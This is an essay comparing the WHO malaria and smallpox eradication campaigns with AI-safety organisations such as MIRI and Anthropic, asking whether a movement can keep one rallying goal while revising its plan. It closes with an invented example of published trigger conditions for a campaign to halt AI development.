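Mosquitoes spread malaria, and experts had long disagreed about how to fight the disease. Some favoured large campaigns against mosquitoes, while others wanted slower local programmes of treatment and drainage. DDT, an insecticide introduced in the 1940s, strengthened the case for a large campaign. Workers had to spray it on the inside walls of houses only once or twice a year, compared with every week for an older insecticide. Trials showed that spraying could stop malaria from spreading, and that the disease didn't always return when spraying ended.

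*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how supporters turned these results into a world campaign. Recruiting one country at a time seemed too slow, so they sought a decision from WHO's governing assembly and lobbied for American money. Paul Russell, a malaria expert at the Rockefeller Foundation, argued in Cold War terms that malaria could make a community vulnerable to "political germs". In 1955 the assembly approved the programme by an overwhelming majority. It gave WHO a mandate to advise countries and coordinate resources, but not the directing authority that 28 countries had proposed. It also set up a special account for contributions, more than 85% of which came from the United States.

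This is good evidence that a single goal can attract support, but it also helped a lot that DDT seemed to work everywhere and that the main donor had political reasons to pay. It's hard to say how much less an appeal for long-term malaria control would have raised.

Critics at the assembly doubted that eradication was feasible in vast regions with poor roads and no public health system. They also feared that people would lose their immunity while the spraying lasted and then catch malaria if it stopped. Nobody knew how to eradicate the disease in tropical Africa. Supporters answered that there was no time to lose, because mosquitoes in Greece had developed resistance to DDT by 1951. But resistance was as good a reason to have a second method ready as it was to hurry.

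### How the plan shut out bad news

In 1956 a WHO expert committee designed the campaign. It defined eradication as ending malaria transmission within a limited time, and so thoroughly that the disease would not return. Control meant reducing malaria for as long as necessary. The planners assumed they already knew everything they needed to, so they saw more research as unnecessary and local changes to the plan as dangerous. A UNICEF official called control "a primitive technique" and expected an eradication campaign to take four or five years, followed by three years of consolidation.

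Other decisions made the plan harder to question. International money went only to countries that accepted both the goal and the approved method, so a government that doubted the method had a financial reason to keep quiet. Health workers stopped draining marshes and protecting people from bites, because the planners thought this worked against eradication. WHO preferred to train new, young staff because experienced malaria experts kept adapting the plan to local conditions, so the people most likely to notice a problem were no longer in charge.

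Some of the campaign's leaders had once supported a more flexible approach. *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa* (2015) describes a 1937 conference in Bandoeng, Indonesia, whose malaria committee called standard procedures "highly inadvisable" and asked for "persistence rather than perfection". Its chairman was Paul Russell, who later defended eradication before the assembly. Emilio Pampana, who took charge of WHO's malaria work in 1948, also attended.

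The older methods sometimes worked very well. Baird (2019), in *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history*, describes how the Indonesian malaria expert Raden Soesilo worked out when mosquito larvae were most numerous in Java's rice paddies and recommended flushing the fields at those times. Within a decade, the share of people with enlarged spleens, a sign of malaria, fell from about 90% to less than 5%. By Baird's account, health workers had almost completely abandoned such methods by 1950 because DDT was so much easier. The eradication goal was therefore not the original reason for their decline, but the funding rules made it harder to bring them back.

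Managers turned advice about using judgement into fixed rules. The expert committee had recommended searching for patients more intensively once their number fell to "manageable proportions". Campaign managers found this too vague, so the committee suggested figures to guide them on when to stop general spraying, such as fewer than 0.5 cases a year per 1,000 people. It also told them to consider the capacity of local health services, but managers soon treated the figures as pass marks for moving to the next phase.

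Warnings took years to have an effect. Reports came from Venezuela and Thailand in the late 1950s that chloroquine, an important malaria drug, was failing. Scientists confirmed resistance in 1960, but the campaign's leaders gave it too little weight because they still expected spraying to end transmission. They did not acknowledge "problem areas" until the mid-1960s, after evidence from southern Mexico confirmed that mosquitoes were avoiding the insecticide. By then, support for research had shrunk and fewer scientists were training in the field.

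Sri Lanka was the most embarrassing case, because WHO had considered it a model for training malaria specialists. Malaria there clearly worsened from 1963 to 1967, and experts had thirty years of knowledge about when epidemics tended to occur. Officials did not react in time, and a severe epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969.

Loyalty to the plan may not fully explain these delays. When the programme began, nobody had a clear idea of how to organise a system to find the last few cases in a country. The planners also learned some things reasonably quickly. By 1962 they recognised that countries needed working health services to keep malaria away, and they started a separate programme to build them, mainly in Africa. But they had no model of the minimum service needed, and they had spent years treating such questions as unnecessary.

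### The money ran out first

American contributions to the special account stopped in 1963, which greatly reduced WHO's capacity to help countries. The assembly changed its strategy only in 1969, when it accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should control it instead. It kept eradication as the ultimate goal. UNICEF and other major partners then moved their support to general health programmes. The economic crisis of the early 1970s reduced funding further, and oil shortages made insecticides more expensive.

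Baird argues that the malaria campaign had offered only complete success or utter failure, so enormous progress looked like defeat, and nobody had prepared a "Plan B". Of the 1.8 billion people who lived with malaria in 1955, 0.7 billion lived in places that had ended transmission by 1969. Many of these places have stayed free of malaria. India's cases fell from an estimated 75 million in 1947 to fewer than 350,000 in 1969, then rose to 6.5 million in 1976, still less than a tenth of the 1947 figure. Tropical Africa gained very little. Only about 4 million of the roughly 220 million people in its malarious areas lived where transmission had ended.

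The goal can't account for all of these gains, because most of them came in areas that already had good control programmes. But advocates of commitment can point out that malaria usually returned when people stopped fighting it. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) identified 75 resurgences in 61 countries. Published accounts blamed weakened control programmes, at least in part, for 68 of them, and resistance to drugs or insecticides for only 24. Many resurgences had several causes. Programmes most often weakened because they lacked money. Thailand, for example, lost its foreign support in 1970 after malaria had fallen sharply. The share of blood tests that found malaria rose from 1.7% in 1969 to 8% within six years.

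These figures make it unlikely that resistance alone defeated the programme, but they are a poor test of whether rigidity did. Only 17 of the 75 resurgences began between 1955 and 1969, and in-depth analysis supported 16% of the suggested causes. The way a programme was planned could also weaken it, because many relied on donors who had promised money for a fixed period to pay for measures the country couldn't afford alone. India's eradication programme used American DDT, and when that support ended, the country was over 30% short of the insecticide it needed in 1965–66. The promise of a quick and final victory helped raise the money, but it also gave donors reason to expect that they could soon stop paying.

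### Smallpox kept its goal and changed its method

WHO's campaign against smallpox had a goal just as absolute, and it succeeded. Its director, D. A. Henderson, made the goal hard to forget. According to a tribute to him, *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, the campaign put the slogan "Smallpox Target Zero" on buildings and T-shirts, and people at its gatherings toasted "To zero".

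WHO's method for eradicating smallpox changed completely. At first, WHO told countries to vaccinate at least 80% of their people. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) describes why this often failed. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found that vaccinators had reached more than 95% of the population, but there were over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the people they had missed. WHO's experts responded to such failures by raising the target to 100%, which critics scorned as impossible.

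Foege (1998) recalls in *Confronting emerging infections* that field staff found a better method during a campaign to end smallpox in 20 countries of West and Central Africa within five years. A year and a half in, he and his colleagues switched from mass vaccination to surveillance and containment, which meant looking for outbreaks and vaccinating the people around them. They reached zero cases on time and under budget. Henderson promoted the new method elsewhere, although many countries resisted it.

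Cohen's review suggests why the smallpox campaign could change. National programmes tried different approaches, and WHO passed on what worked. Henderson wanted staff to judge progress by the number of cases, not vaccinations. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* credits research, which continued throughout the campaign, with vaccines that survived heat and better instruments for giving them. The planners also had the failure of malaria eradication in mind, so they gave countries principles and example methods instead of orders. Like the malaria planners, they preferred to hire young people, but they did so because they expected young recruits to be more receptive to new ideas.

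People working on smallpox also agreed less than the slogan suggests. WHO's director-general expected the campaign to fail, and WHO staff disagreed about the approach, and even about whether eradication was possible, until the last case.

Smallpox was an easier target, however. The vaccine gave strong, lasting protection, whereas malaria workers had to keep spraying houses and treating patients. Nearly everyone who caught smallpox had symptoms that even schoolchildren could recognise, while many people carry malaria without symptoms. Malaria can also spread much faster. Henderson himself didn't believe anyone could repeat the success against malaria with the tools available. The comparison shows that a campaign can keep an absolute goal and still replace its main method, but it can't show that a more flexible malaria programme would have succeeded.

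*A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System for Monitoring Dog Rabies Vaccination* describes a similar change in the campaign against rinderpest, a cattle disease and the second disease ever eradicated. Annual mass vaccination failed in countries such as Ethiopia and Sudan, but those countries succeeded within a few years once they concentrated on infected communities. Both of these examples are successes, though, and most accounts of the smallpox campaign come from senior American and European staff, who may overstate how open-minded they were. The campaign's flexibility also had limits. In Bangladeshi villages, vaccinators sometimes broke down doors and chased people who ran away.

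### A research institute gives up on its own research

AI groups have changed course too. A group that changes course may look for a new way to reach the same goal, as the smallpox campaign did, or it may adopt a different goal. It may also drop a promise because keeping it would put the group at a disadvantage. Changing methods or goals can be a sign that the group has learned something. Dropping a promise can also be a response to evidence, but it may harm outsiders who relied on the promise.

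The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has changed both its approach and its goal. Its chief executive, Bourgon (2024), recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to believe that this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute was working on how to make such AI safe. Bourgon describes all of its work since 2000 as one mission, to make the long-term future go well, but trying to prevent a disaster from AI is a very different goal from racing to build it.

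The institute then tried several routes to safe AI, including mathematical theory from 2013 and a more engineering-heavy research programme from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the 2017 research push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. They spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 the institute made policy and public communication its priorities, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives the objective as "Shut it Down".

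Bourgon gives two reasons for the change. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and some of them thought GPT-4 brought the danger closer. They had also become somewhat more hopeful about policy, because officials and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than they had expected. At a forum in the US Senate, for example, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely AI was to cause a doomsday. Bourgon still considered policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work.

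The group's leaders gave up on a research programme after about three years and said so in public, which is good evidence that a committed group can admit failure. But the failure fitted what they already feared, so they could abandon the programme without questioning their belief that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Evidence that advanced AI is easier to control than they think would be a harder test.

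The new position may also be harder to leave. Few people outside the field knew about the 2017 research programme, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have since published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI (2025) based its December 2025 appeal for $6 million on the campaign. The appeal described the institute's main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research to make such AI safe. Unlike Bourgon's history, it left out that the founders wanted to speed AI up in the first few years. In October 2026 MIRI was still publishing material for the campaign, including a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance.

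MIRI left some room to adapt. If governments won't agree to a halt, Bourgon wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop AI development later. His update also includes dissent from a colleague who supported some campaigning but thought the institute would achieve more in the longer run through research, especially research that could persuade regulators and AI companies. A reader was harsher, predicting that MIRI would fail at politics while discouraging people from doing technical work.

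### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional commitments, in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

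On 24 February 2026 the company stopped committing to this unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) explained the decision by reviewing its original hopes for the policy, some of which had been met. Staff had built better filters against requests for help with weapons because they needed to comply, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish such policies.

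Anthropic had also hoped that once a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its tests couldn't settle whether its models had crossed one. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Like the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, the company couldn't tell exactly where the danger began, which weakened its case for asking others to hold back.

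Its other reasons were political and competitive. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Slashdot quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

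The new policy still requires a delay in some situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its relevant competitors can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and to grade its progress towards public goals. By the end of May, it had revised the policy three more times.

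The critics mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break the commitment. But he thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He adds that the previous version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent protection, whereas the new one may let Anthropic reach that threshold first. Oliver Habryka says the old policy should never have been published, and that the company was right to abandon it but should face consequences for breaking its word.

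They also disagree about what Anthropic promised. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily get a different impression. One commenter on his post says that people chose careers because of the promise. Karnofsky suspects there is some truth in this but has seen few specific examples.

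Anthropic's board had no instruction to hold the company to its earlier commitment, and it approved the change unanimously. Bolton and colleagues identified this weakness in contracts that penalise a leader for changing course, because the people who could enforce the contract may, like the leader, prefer to cancel it.

The commitment may also have affected how the company judged evidence. According to the same commenter, Karnofsky described "wrong incentives" under the old policy when staff had to declare whether a model had crossed a threshold. A company has a reason to avoid finding a danger if the finding would force it to accept burdensome restrictions.

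Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic learned that its tests were less decisive and governments slower than it had hoped. But it already had competitors when it made the promise, and some critics had predicted that competition would weaken it. The company concedes in its policy that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's promise was, if anything, too easy to reverse, whereas people who warn against commitment usually worry that a group will hold its position for too long.

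### Do AI safety researchers conform?

The argument over Anthropic's policy also included claims about conformity in the wider field. Habryka recalls a debate around 2023 about whether to ask governments to slow AI down directly. The alternative was to develop tests for dangerous abilities and persuade companies and governments to commit to safeguards that the results would trigger. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, he estimates that about 60% of the field's talent and funding went to plans based on such tests, and says that testing models became the most prestigious work in AI safety. If he's right, much of the field nearly united behind one plan that depended on political support, which came more slowly than its backers had hoped.

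Other commenters dispute this. One says that Habryka overlooks a lot of work on understanding and reducing the risk of AI systems with harmful goals, and that the two testing organisations he names, METR and Apollo Research, moved away from the plan at least a year earlier. Someone from METR says that only two or three of its current employees had full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter names more than a dozen who had been part of the AI safety community. Part of this disagreement is about whom to count, and nobody in the exchange offers data on the whole field.

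Even if the 60% figure is correct, it doesn't show that anyone conformed, because many people could have reached the same conclusion independently. MIRI's 2023 poll of its researchers has the same problem. Most expected AI with general human-level ability within ten years, and one expected it to take 52. A group that hires people who share its outlook would get a result like this without pressuring anyone.

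There is some direct evidence of pressure on doubters. When a reader objected that Anthropic's original policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, who works there, replied that it was hard to take the reader's other points seriously and complained of "exceedingly lazy takes". Habryka says that people often dismissed doubters in this way. Hubinger maintains that he was defending how clearly the policy stated its conditions and never said they couldn't change. Replies like his could discourage people from raising doubts, but a few exchanges selected by a critic don't show how common this is.

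The same discussions contain evidence against strong conformity. One participant said Habryka's view of these policies had "aged better than mine" and planned to write about the mistake. Hubinger now says people should put less weight on the theory behind the original policy. MIRI included a colleague's objection in its own strategy announcement.

All of this testimony comes from people who were willing to argue in public, often about an organisation they worked for or distrusted. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* also reports an impression when it says that pressure to conform makes some researchers reluctant to endorse an international agreement. Researchers who keep their doubts private are unlikely to appear in such discussions. An anonymous survey could ask them which endgame they favour and whether they would say so to their employer or main funder.

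## Can a movement keep one rallying goal and still change its plan?

A campaign that discovers a mistake still has to correct it without losing the supporters its goal attracted. It could make this easier by rallying people around an intermediate stage instead of a final outcome, or by committing to an outcome but not to a way of reaching it. It could also attach a condition to its demand, or ask for one thing in public while privately preparing for several.

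### Aiming for a waystation

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate stage he calls viatopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines it as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

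MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which means working out what the ideal society looks like and heading for it. He argues that people in every generation have been confident they knew, and that their descendants found them obviously wrong. He also contrasts it with solving urgent problems one by one, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot of merit in that approach but doubts that it can cope with many huge problems at once. It gives a government no way to decide whether to speed AI up to get cures for diseases sooner, or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

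In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described some cases where viatopia and protopianism would recommend different actions. A protopian, who fixes problems one at a time, might rush to build advanced AI because people are dying of diseases it could cure, whereas MacAskill would accept some delay to avoid getting stuck in a bad future. He would also distribute power widely, although many people who worry about existential risk would rather leave dangerous technology to a few actors. He suggests forbidding settlement of other star systems before 2100, because the first settlers might gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

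In a footnote, MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) defines viatopia more exactly. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that future scores 100 and extinction scores 0, a society with a 55% chance of the best feasible future and a 45% chance of extinction scores 55 and qualifies, while a perfectly safe society certain to reach a future worth 40 does not. By this definition, a viatopia could be far more dangerous than anything Katzke and Bullock would call an endgame, though MacAskill presumably doesn't want such a dangerous society, since he lists very low catastrophic risk among a viatopia's likely features.

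### Would anyone march for it?

Viatopia is harder to picture than the adventurers. MacAskill's provisional list has ten features, including material abundance, the ability to avoid war, and collective deliberation in which better arguments win. In Carton and colleagues' toy-design experiment, a vivid vision lost its advantage when it came with nine abstract values. When interviewer Rob Wiblin asked whether viatopia was "slightly vacuous", MacAskill granted that it was not very substantive and called it a framework for organising thought.

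Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, tries to make viatopia more appealing by first offering the public secure food and shelter, better health and much longer lives. Arel expects people to take more interest in humanity's distant future once they have these things. This offer might well attract supporters, but AI companies also promise abundance and cures, so a voter who wanted those things might reasonably conclude that the companies should move faster.

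Tristan Katz raised a similar worry in a reply to MacAskill's essay. He thinks the priority should be delaying superintelligence until people can make it safe, and that describing a good future with superintelligence may give readers the wrong idea. Another commenter, Jonas Hallgren, answered that people often find it easier to act on a positive vision than on a warning.

Viatopia also does little for coordination. MacAskill opposes a pause in AI development now. He expects a ban on new training runs would let less scrupulous companies catch up with the leaders. He also expects everyone would keep stockpiling chips, so progress could be even faster if somebody broke the ban. Katz could accept viatopia as the aim and still lobby for the delay MacAskill opposes. Katzke and Bullock hoped stated goals would make such clashes rarer.

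Other readers doubted that people would be any better at designing a viatopia than a utopia. One answer is that it's easier to see that extinction or a permanent dictatorship would close off options than to say which society is best. This answer works for the features that concern safety but not for those that concern deliberation, because, as the commenter Wei Dai pointed out, people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected more bluntly that the "we" who are supposed to agree on a direction can't agree on anything important.

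Charbel-Raphael, another commenter, thinks the hard part is making viatopia a shared culture, because shared values usually emerge from history rather than design. Charbel-Raphael also proposes six principles for organisations building superintelligence to sign, such as preserving options and keeping AI systems correctable. These organisations might sign readily. Arel says that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, under which developers should avoid existential risk and share AI's benefits widely. All three still went on to compete to build the most powerful systems.

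MacAskill's idea is more useful for checking a plan than for recruiting people to carry it out. A campaigner can use it to ask whether people could still leave a proposed endgame if it turned out badly.

### A fixed goal with an open route

The smallpox campaign kept its goal of zero cases while it replaced its main method. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow something similar for AI. Its goal of preventing superintelligence until it can be built safely is fixed, but governments could adjust the rules. At first, they would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations (the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require approval for runs above 10²².

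These limits would soon need adjusting. The proposal cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could match a model trained at the 10²⁴ limit with a hundredth of the operations, and would no longer need approval. Sudden advances could bring that date forward. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore also restricts research, and lets a small council, initially the United States and China, change the rules quickly. If a campaign had made "no training above 10²⁴" its slogan, the number would soon be out of date.

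A campaign that commits only to its goal can change its plan and still keep the supporters who joined for that goal. But it loses some coordination, because specialists fit their work to the plan. Even if the director in the earlier example promised never to abandon the goal of preventing superintelligence, her lawyer wouldn't know whether to draft a treaty or a national law.

It can also be unclear which part is the goal. Scher and colleagues see a halt as a way to avoid extinction, but a volunteer holding a "ban superintelligence" sign may see the halt itself as the goal. The director could guard against error by choosing a more general goal, such as keeping AI under human control, but more rival plans would fit it, including some that her volunteers oppose. And being able to change the plan doesn't help if the goal is unattainable, as malaria eradication may have been in tropical Africa.

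### Small wins

In *Small Wins* (1984), the psychologist Karl Weick argued that people often define social problems on such a large scale that they feel overwhelmed and stop thinking clearly. He advised them to pursue concrete, finished results of moderate importance. Each win attracts allies and makes the next proposal easier to pass. It is also a small experiment that reveals who will resist and how strongly.

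Weick illustrated this with someone who has to count a thousand sheets of paper and loses count at every interruption. If they count straight through, they can lose almost all their work to an interruption near the end, but if they put the sheets in piles of a hundred, they lose at most about one pile's worth.

Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version of their agreement, which starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and works up to the full halt. Knowing where its AI chips are would be useful to a government even if the treaty never happened. MacAskill opposes a pause now, but he also supports tracking chips. He would also require leading American developers to publish how their AI is meant to behave and to provide strong evidence that it has no hidden goal. He thinks these measures are much more likely to happen than an international pause.

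Weick didn't expect small wins to lead in a straight line to a big one, since each win changes what is possible next. This helps a movement learn, but it could win for years without getting any closer to a halt. Partial success may also provide little protection if one developer outside a treaty could still build superintelligence. And supporters may mistake a small win for the whole goal, as the public did when politicians adopted the word "freeze". A campaign could reduce that risk by saying after each win how far it falls short of the goal.

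### A demand with a condition

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 superintelligence statement asks for a prohibition that would last until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A condition like this lets campaigners call for a prohibition while leaving room for new evidence. People who expect to wait five years can sign alongside people who expect to wait a century. The drawback is that the campaign can't say how long the prohibition would last.

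It also has to specify who decides when the condition is met, which the statement leaves open. Scher and colleagues give more specific conditions for lifting their halt. They suggest that researchers should first have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. There should also be strong controls on misuse, an established consensus that alignment methods work for superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. The council that governs the agreement would presumably judge all this, so the United States and China would decide when to end their own burdensome commitment.

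Scientific consensus may be very hard to reach. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If consensus requires nine in ten experts to agree, just over a tenth of them can keep the ban in place indefinitely, but if it requires only three-quarters, governments could go ahead while a quarter of the experts expected disaster.

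A halt might also delay the evidence needed to end it. MacAskill thinks researchers can learn most from AI systems one generation short of the most dangerous ones, and an early halt would stop anyone from building those. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a developer who waits may build a dangerous system before stopping. If both are right, stopping early is safest, but it would then take longest to learn whether restarting was safe.

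Pollsters could measure public support, but the statement doesn't specify which public it means. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by one of its signers, argues that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. Such a consensus would require support well beyond the countries that build superintelligence.

A condition can also trigger a halt. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes that a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, should announce when AI has begun to dramatically accelerate its own development. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for a month and convene an international convention. In the interview, he suggests that the panel include prominent figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with some sceptics. Their announcement would turn a gradual change into an event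 that everyone knew about, which could help governments act together.

When the evidence is too unclear for experts to agree, a ban that needs their consensus to end stays in place, while a pause that needs their verdict to begin doesn't start. Unclear evidence may well be the norm, as it was in Anthropic's tests, so campaigners should care at least as much about what happens while the evidence is unclear as about the exact threshold.

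Biologists once ended a conditional halt successfully. In 1974 they voluntarily stopped some DNA-splicing experiments, and seven months later, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on precautions that allowed most of the work to resume. They could meet their condition by agreeing on precautions that matched the risks, without proving that every experiment was safe. Thorsteinson mentions this pause in a forum comment but doubts that a voluntary one would work for AI. Most of those biologists could do other research during the pause, and they had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

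If nobody can ever meet the condition for lifting the ban, the campaign is in effect demanding a permanent ban, and people who signed up for a temporary one could fairly feel misled. If the condition is vague, a government that wants to resume development can appoint a friendly panel and declare the condition met.

### One message, several plans

A movement has good reasons to campaign publicly for one goal while planning for several. Most people will hear only a sentence or two from any campaign. Politicians bargain, so a group that announces its fallback may get only the fallback. Preparing only for success would also be reckless, since even the AI Futures Project thinks its own plan is unlikely to happen.

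Arel recommends a gap between the public message and the full plan. Arel thinks advocates presenting viatopia to the public needn't mention "weird sci-fi possibilities" or the deep future and can talk about making life steadily better. But the full plan is for humanity to reflect until it knows what to do with the deep future, and to strictly forbid anyone from leaving the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, before then. Some people who liked the message might object to that rule. Arel published the message and the plan together, so nobody has been deceived. A campaign that published only the message would gain support that some people might withdraw if they learned the plan.

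A group can simplify its public message without being dishonest. If it demands a ban while quietly drafting an emergency shutdown law, it has left out something its supporters would probably welcome. But it is deceiving them if it privately thinks a ban would be harmful and demands one only to get a better compromise. Leaders could ask whether volunteers would still give up their weekends after reading the internal plan. Gabriel Alfour's argument that people who believe in the extinction risk should say so also applies here, because supporters have an equally good claim to know what a group wants.

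Secret plans are also likely to come out, because staff change jobs and politicians compare what they have heard. In Dorison and colleagues' experiment, people trusted someone less for abandoning a project. They might trust a group even less if it had never fully meant what it asked for.

A secret fallback plan makes coordination harder even if it never leaks. Allies can't prepare for a plan they don't know about, and staff who do know have less reason to build their work around the public goal. The group may keep its crowds and donations while the secret lasts, but other organisations will be planning around the wrong goal.

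### Publishing the "ifs"

A movement could prepare for several outcomes more openly by using the conditional theories of victory that Katzke and Bullock describe in an essay for Convergence Analysis. If one scenario holds, people pursue endgame A with strategy X, and if another holds, endgame B with strategy Y. The scenarios differ in factors such as how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. A campaign could keep its public demand short and publish the if-then plans on its website.

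The campaign couldn't plan for every possible future, since three yes-or-no questions produce eight scenarios and five produce 32. It would have to pick the few findings that would change what it asks for and that people with different views can observe. "If alignment turns out to be hard" is a poor trigger because experts disagree about whether it already has.

Some AI companies have published triggers, as Anthropic did in its original scaling policy. OpenAI's 2018 charter went further, with a trigger that would have changed the company's whole strategy. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AI with general human-level ability first, and to help it instead. The charter said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But it didn't name anyone outside the company to judge whether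 a rival was safety-conscious, or set dates for considering the question.

No campaign for a ban or pause is known to have published a list of findings that would lead it to change its demand. Scher and colleagues' proposal comes closest, but it sets conditions for governments to lift a halt, not for campaigners to stop asking for one.

### What a halt campaign could write down

A campaign for an international halt to training more capable AI could publish, before it launches, a list of three findings that would lead it to change its demand. The figures in the example below are invented, but the first two findings reflect concerns in Scher and colleagues' proposal.

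| Finding | Evidence required | New demand |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power no longer work | Two independent laboratories use fewer than 10²² operations to train a model as capable as those the halt would forbid | Controls on the use of dangerous models, and more money for defences |
| Safety methods work better than expected | For three years, outside researchers, including known critics, find and fix the dangerous behaviour in each new generation of models before release | Development in stages under international supervision |
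| Governments will not negotiate | Two years after the launch, the United States and China have not opened formal talks | A narrower agreement to pause once AI automates AI research, with inspections ready beforehand |

A panel of five people reviews the evidence. The campaign chooses two, a group of its critics chooses two, and those four choose a chair. None of them may work for the campaign or an AI company. The panel meets every six months on dates announced in advance, and any two members can call an extra meeting within 30 days. Staff can send it evidence anonymously, so a researcher whose director has ignored her warnings can take them to the panel. The panel publishes its decision along with any dissent. The campaign's board then has 60 days to adopt the new demand or explain publicly why it won't.

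Suppose that after 14 months a university laboratory trains a model cheap and capable enough to count towards the first finding. Two reviewers call a meeting, but no second laboratory has repeated the result, so the panel keeps the current demand and announces what evidence it is waiting for. A second laboratory repeats the result before the 18-month meeting, and the panel votes four to one that the evidence is sufficient. The campaign then switches to asking for controls on the use of dangerous models. Its lawyer knew from the launch that the demand might change, so she wrote enforcement clauses that would suit either one. She loses much less work than she would have if the director had changed the demand without warning.

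The campaign may also lose less trust, because supporters who could read the list of conditions before they joined might see the change as a promise kept. This is only a guess, since participants in Dorison and colleagues' study judged people who had announced no such conditions, but researchers could easily repeat the experiment with conditions added. In the earlier break-even example, if conditions raised a committed group's chance of switching from 30% to 60% without hurting coordination, committing would be the better choice no matter how likely the goal was to be wrong.

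Opponents would also read the list. An AI company could pay for research that appears to show the second finding, and quote the list as proof that even campaigners have doubts. The third finding is even easier to exploit, because governments can bring it about by doing nothing for two years. The campaign might therefore plan only a limited response to the third finding, such as moving half its budget to the narrower agreement while still asking for a halt.

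Managers may also turn the figures into rigid pass marks, as the malaria campaign's managers did. No list will include every important surprise, so the panel needs permission to raise findings that nobody foresaw. The panel can't make the board obey, and a board that agrees with its director may ignore it, just as Anthropic's board approved the change to its scaling policy. But the board would have to ignore the panel publicly, and donors and volunteers who disagreed could leave.
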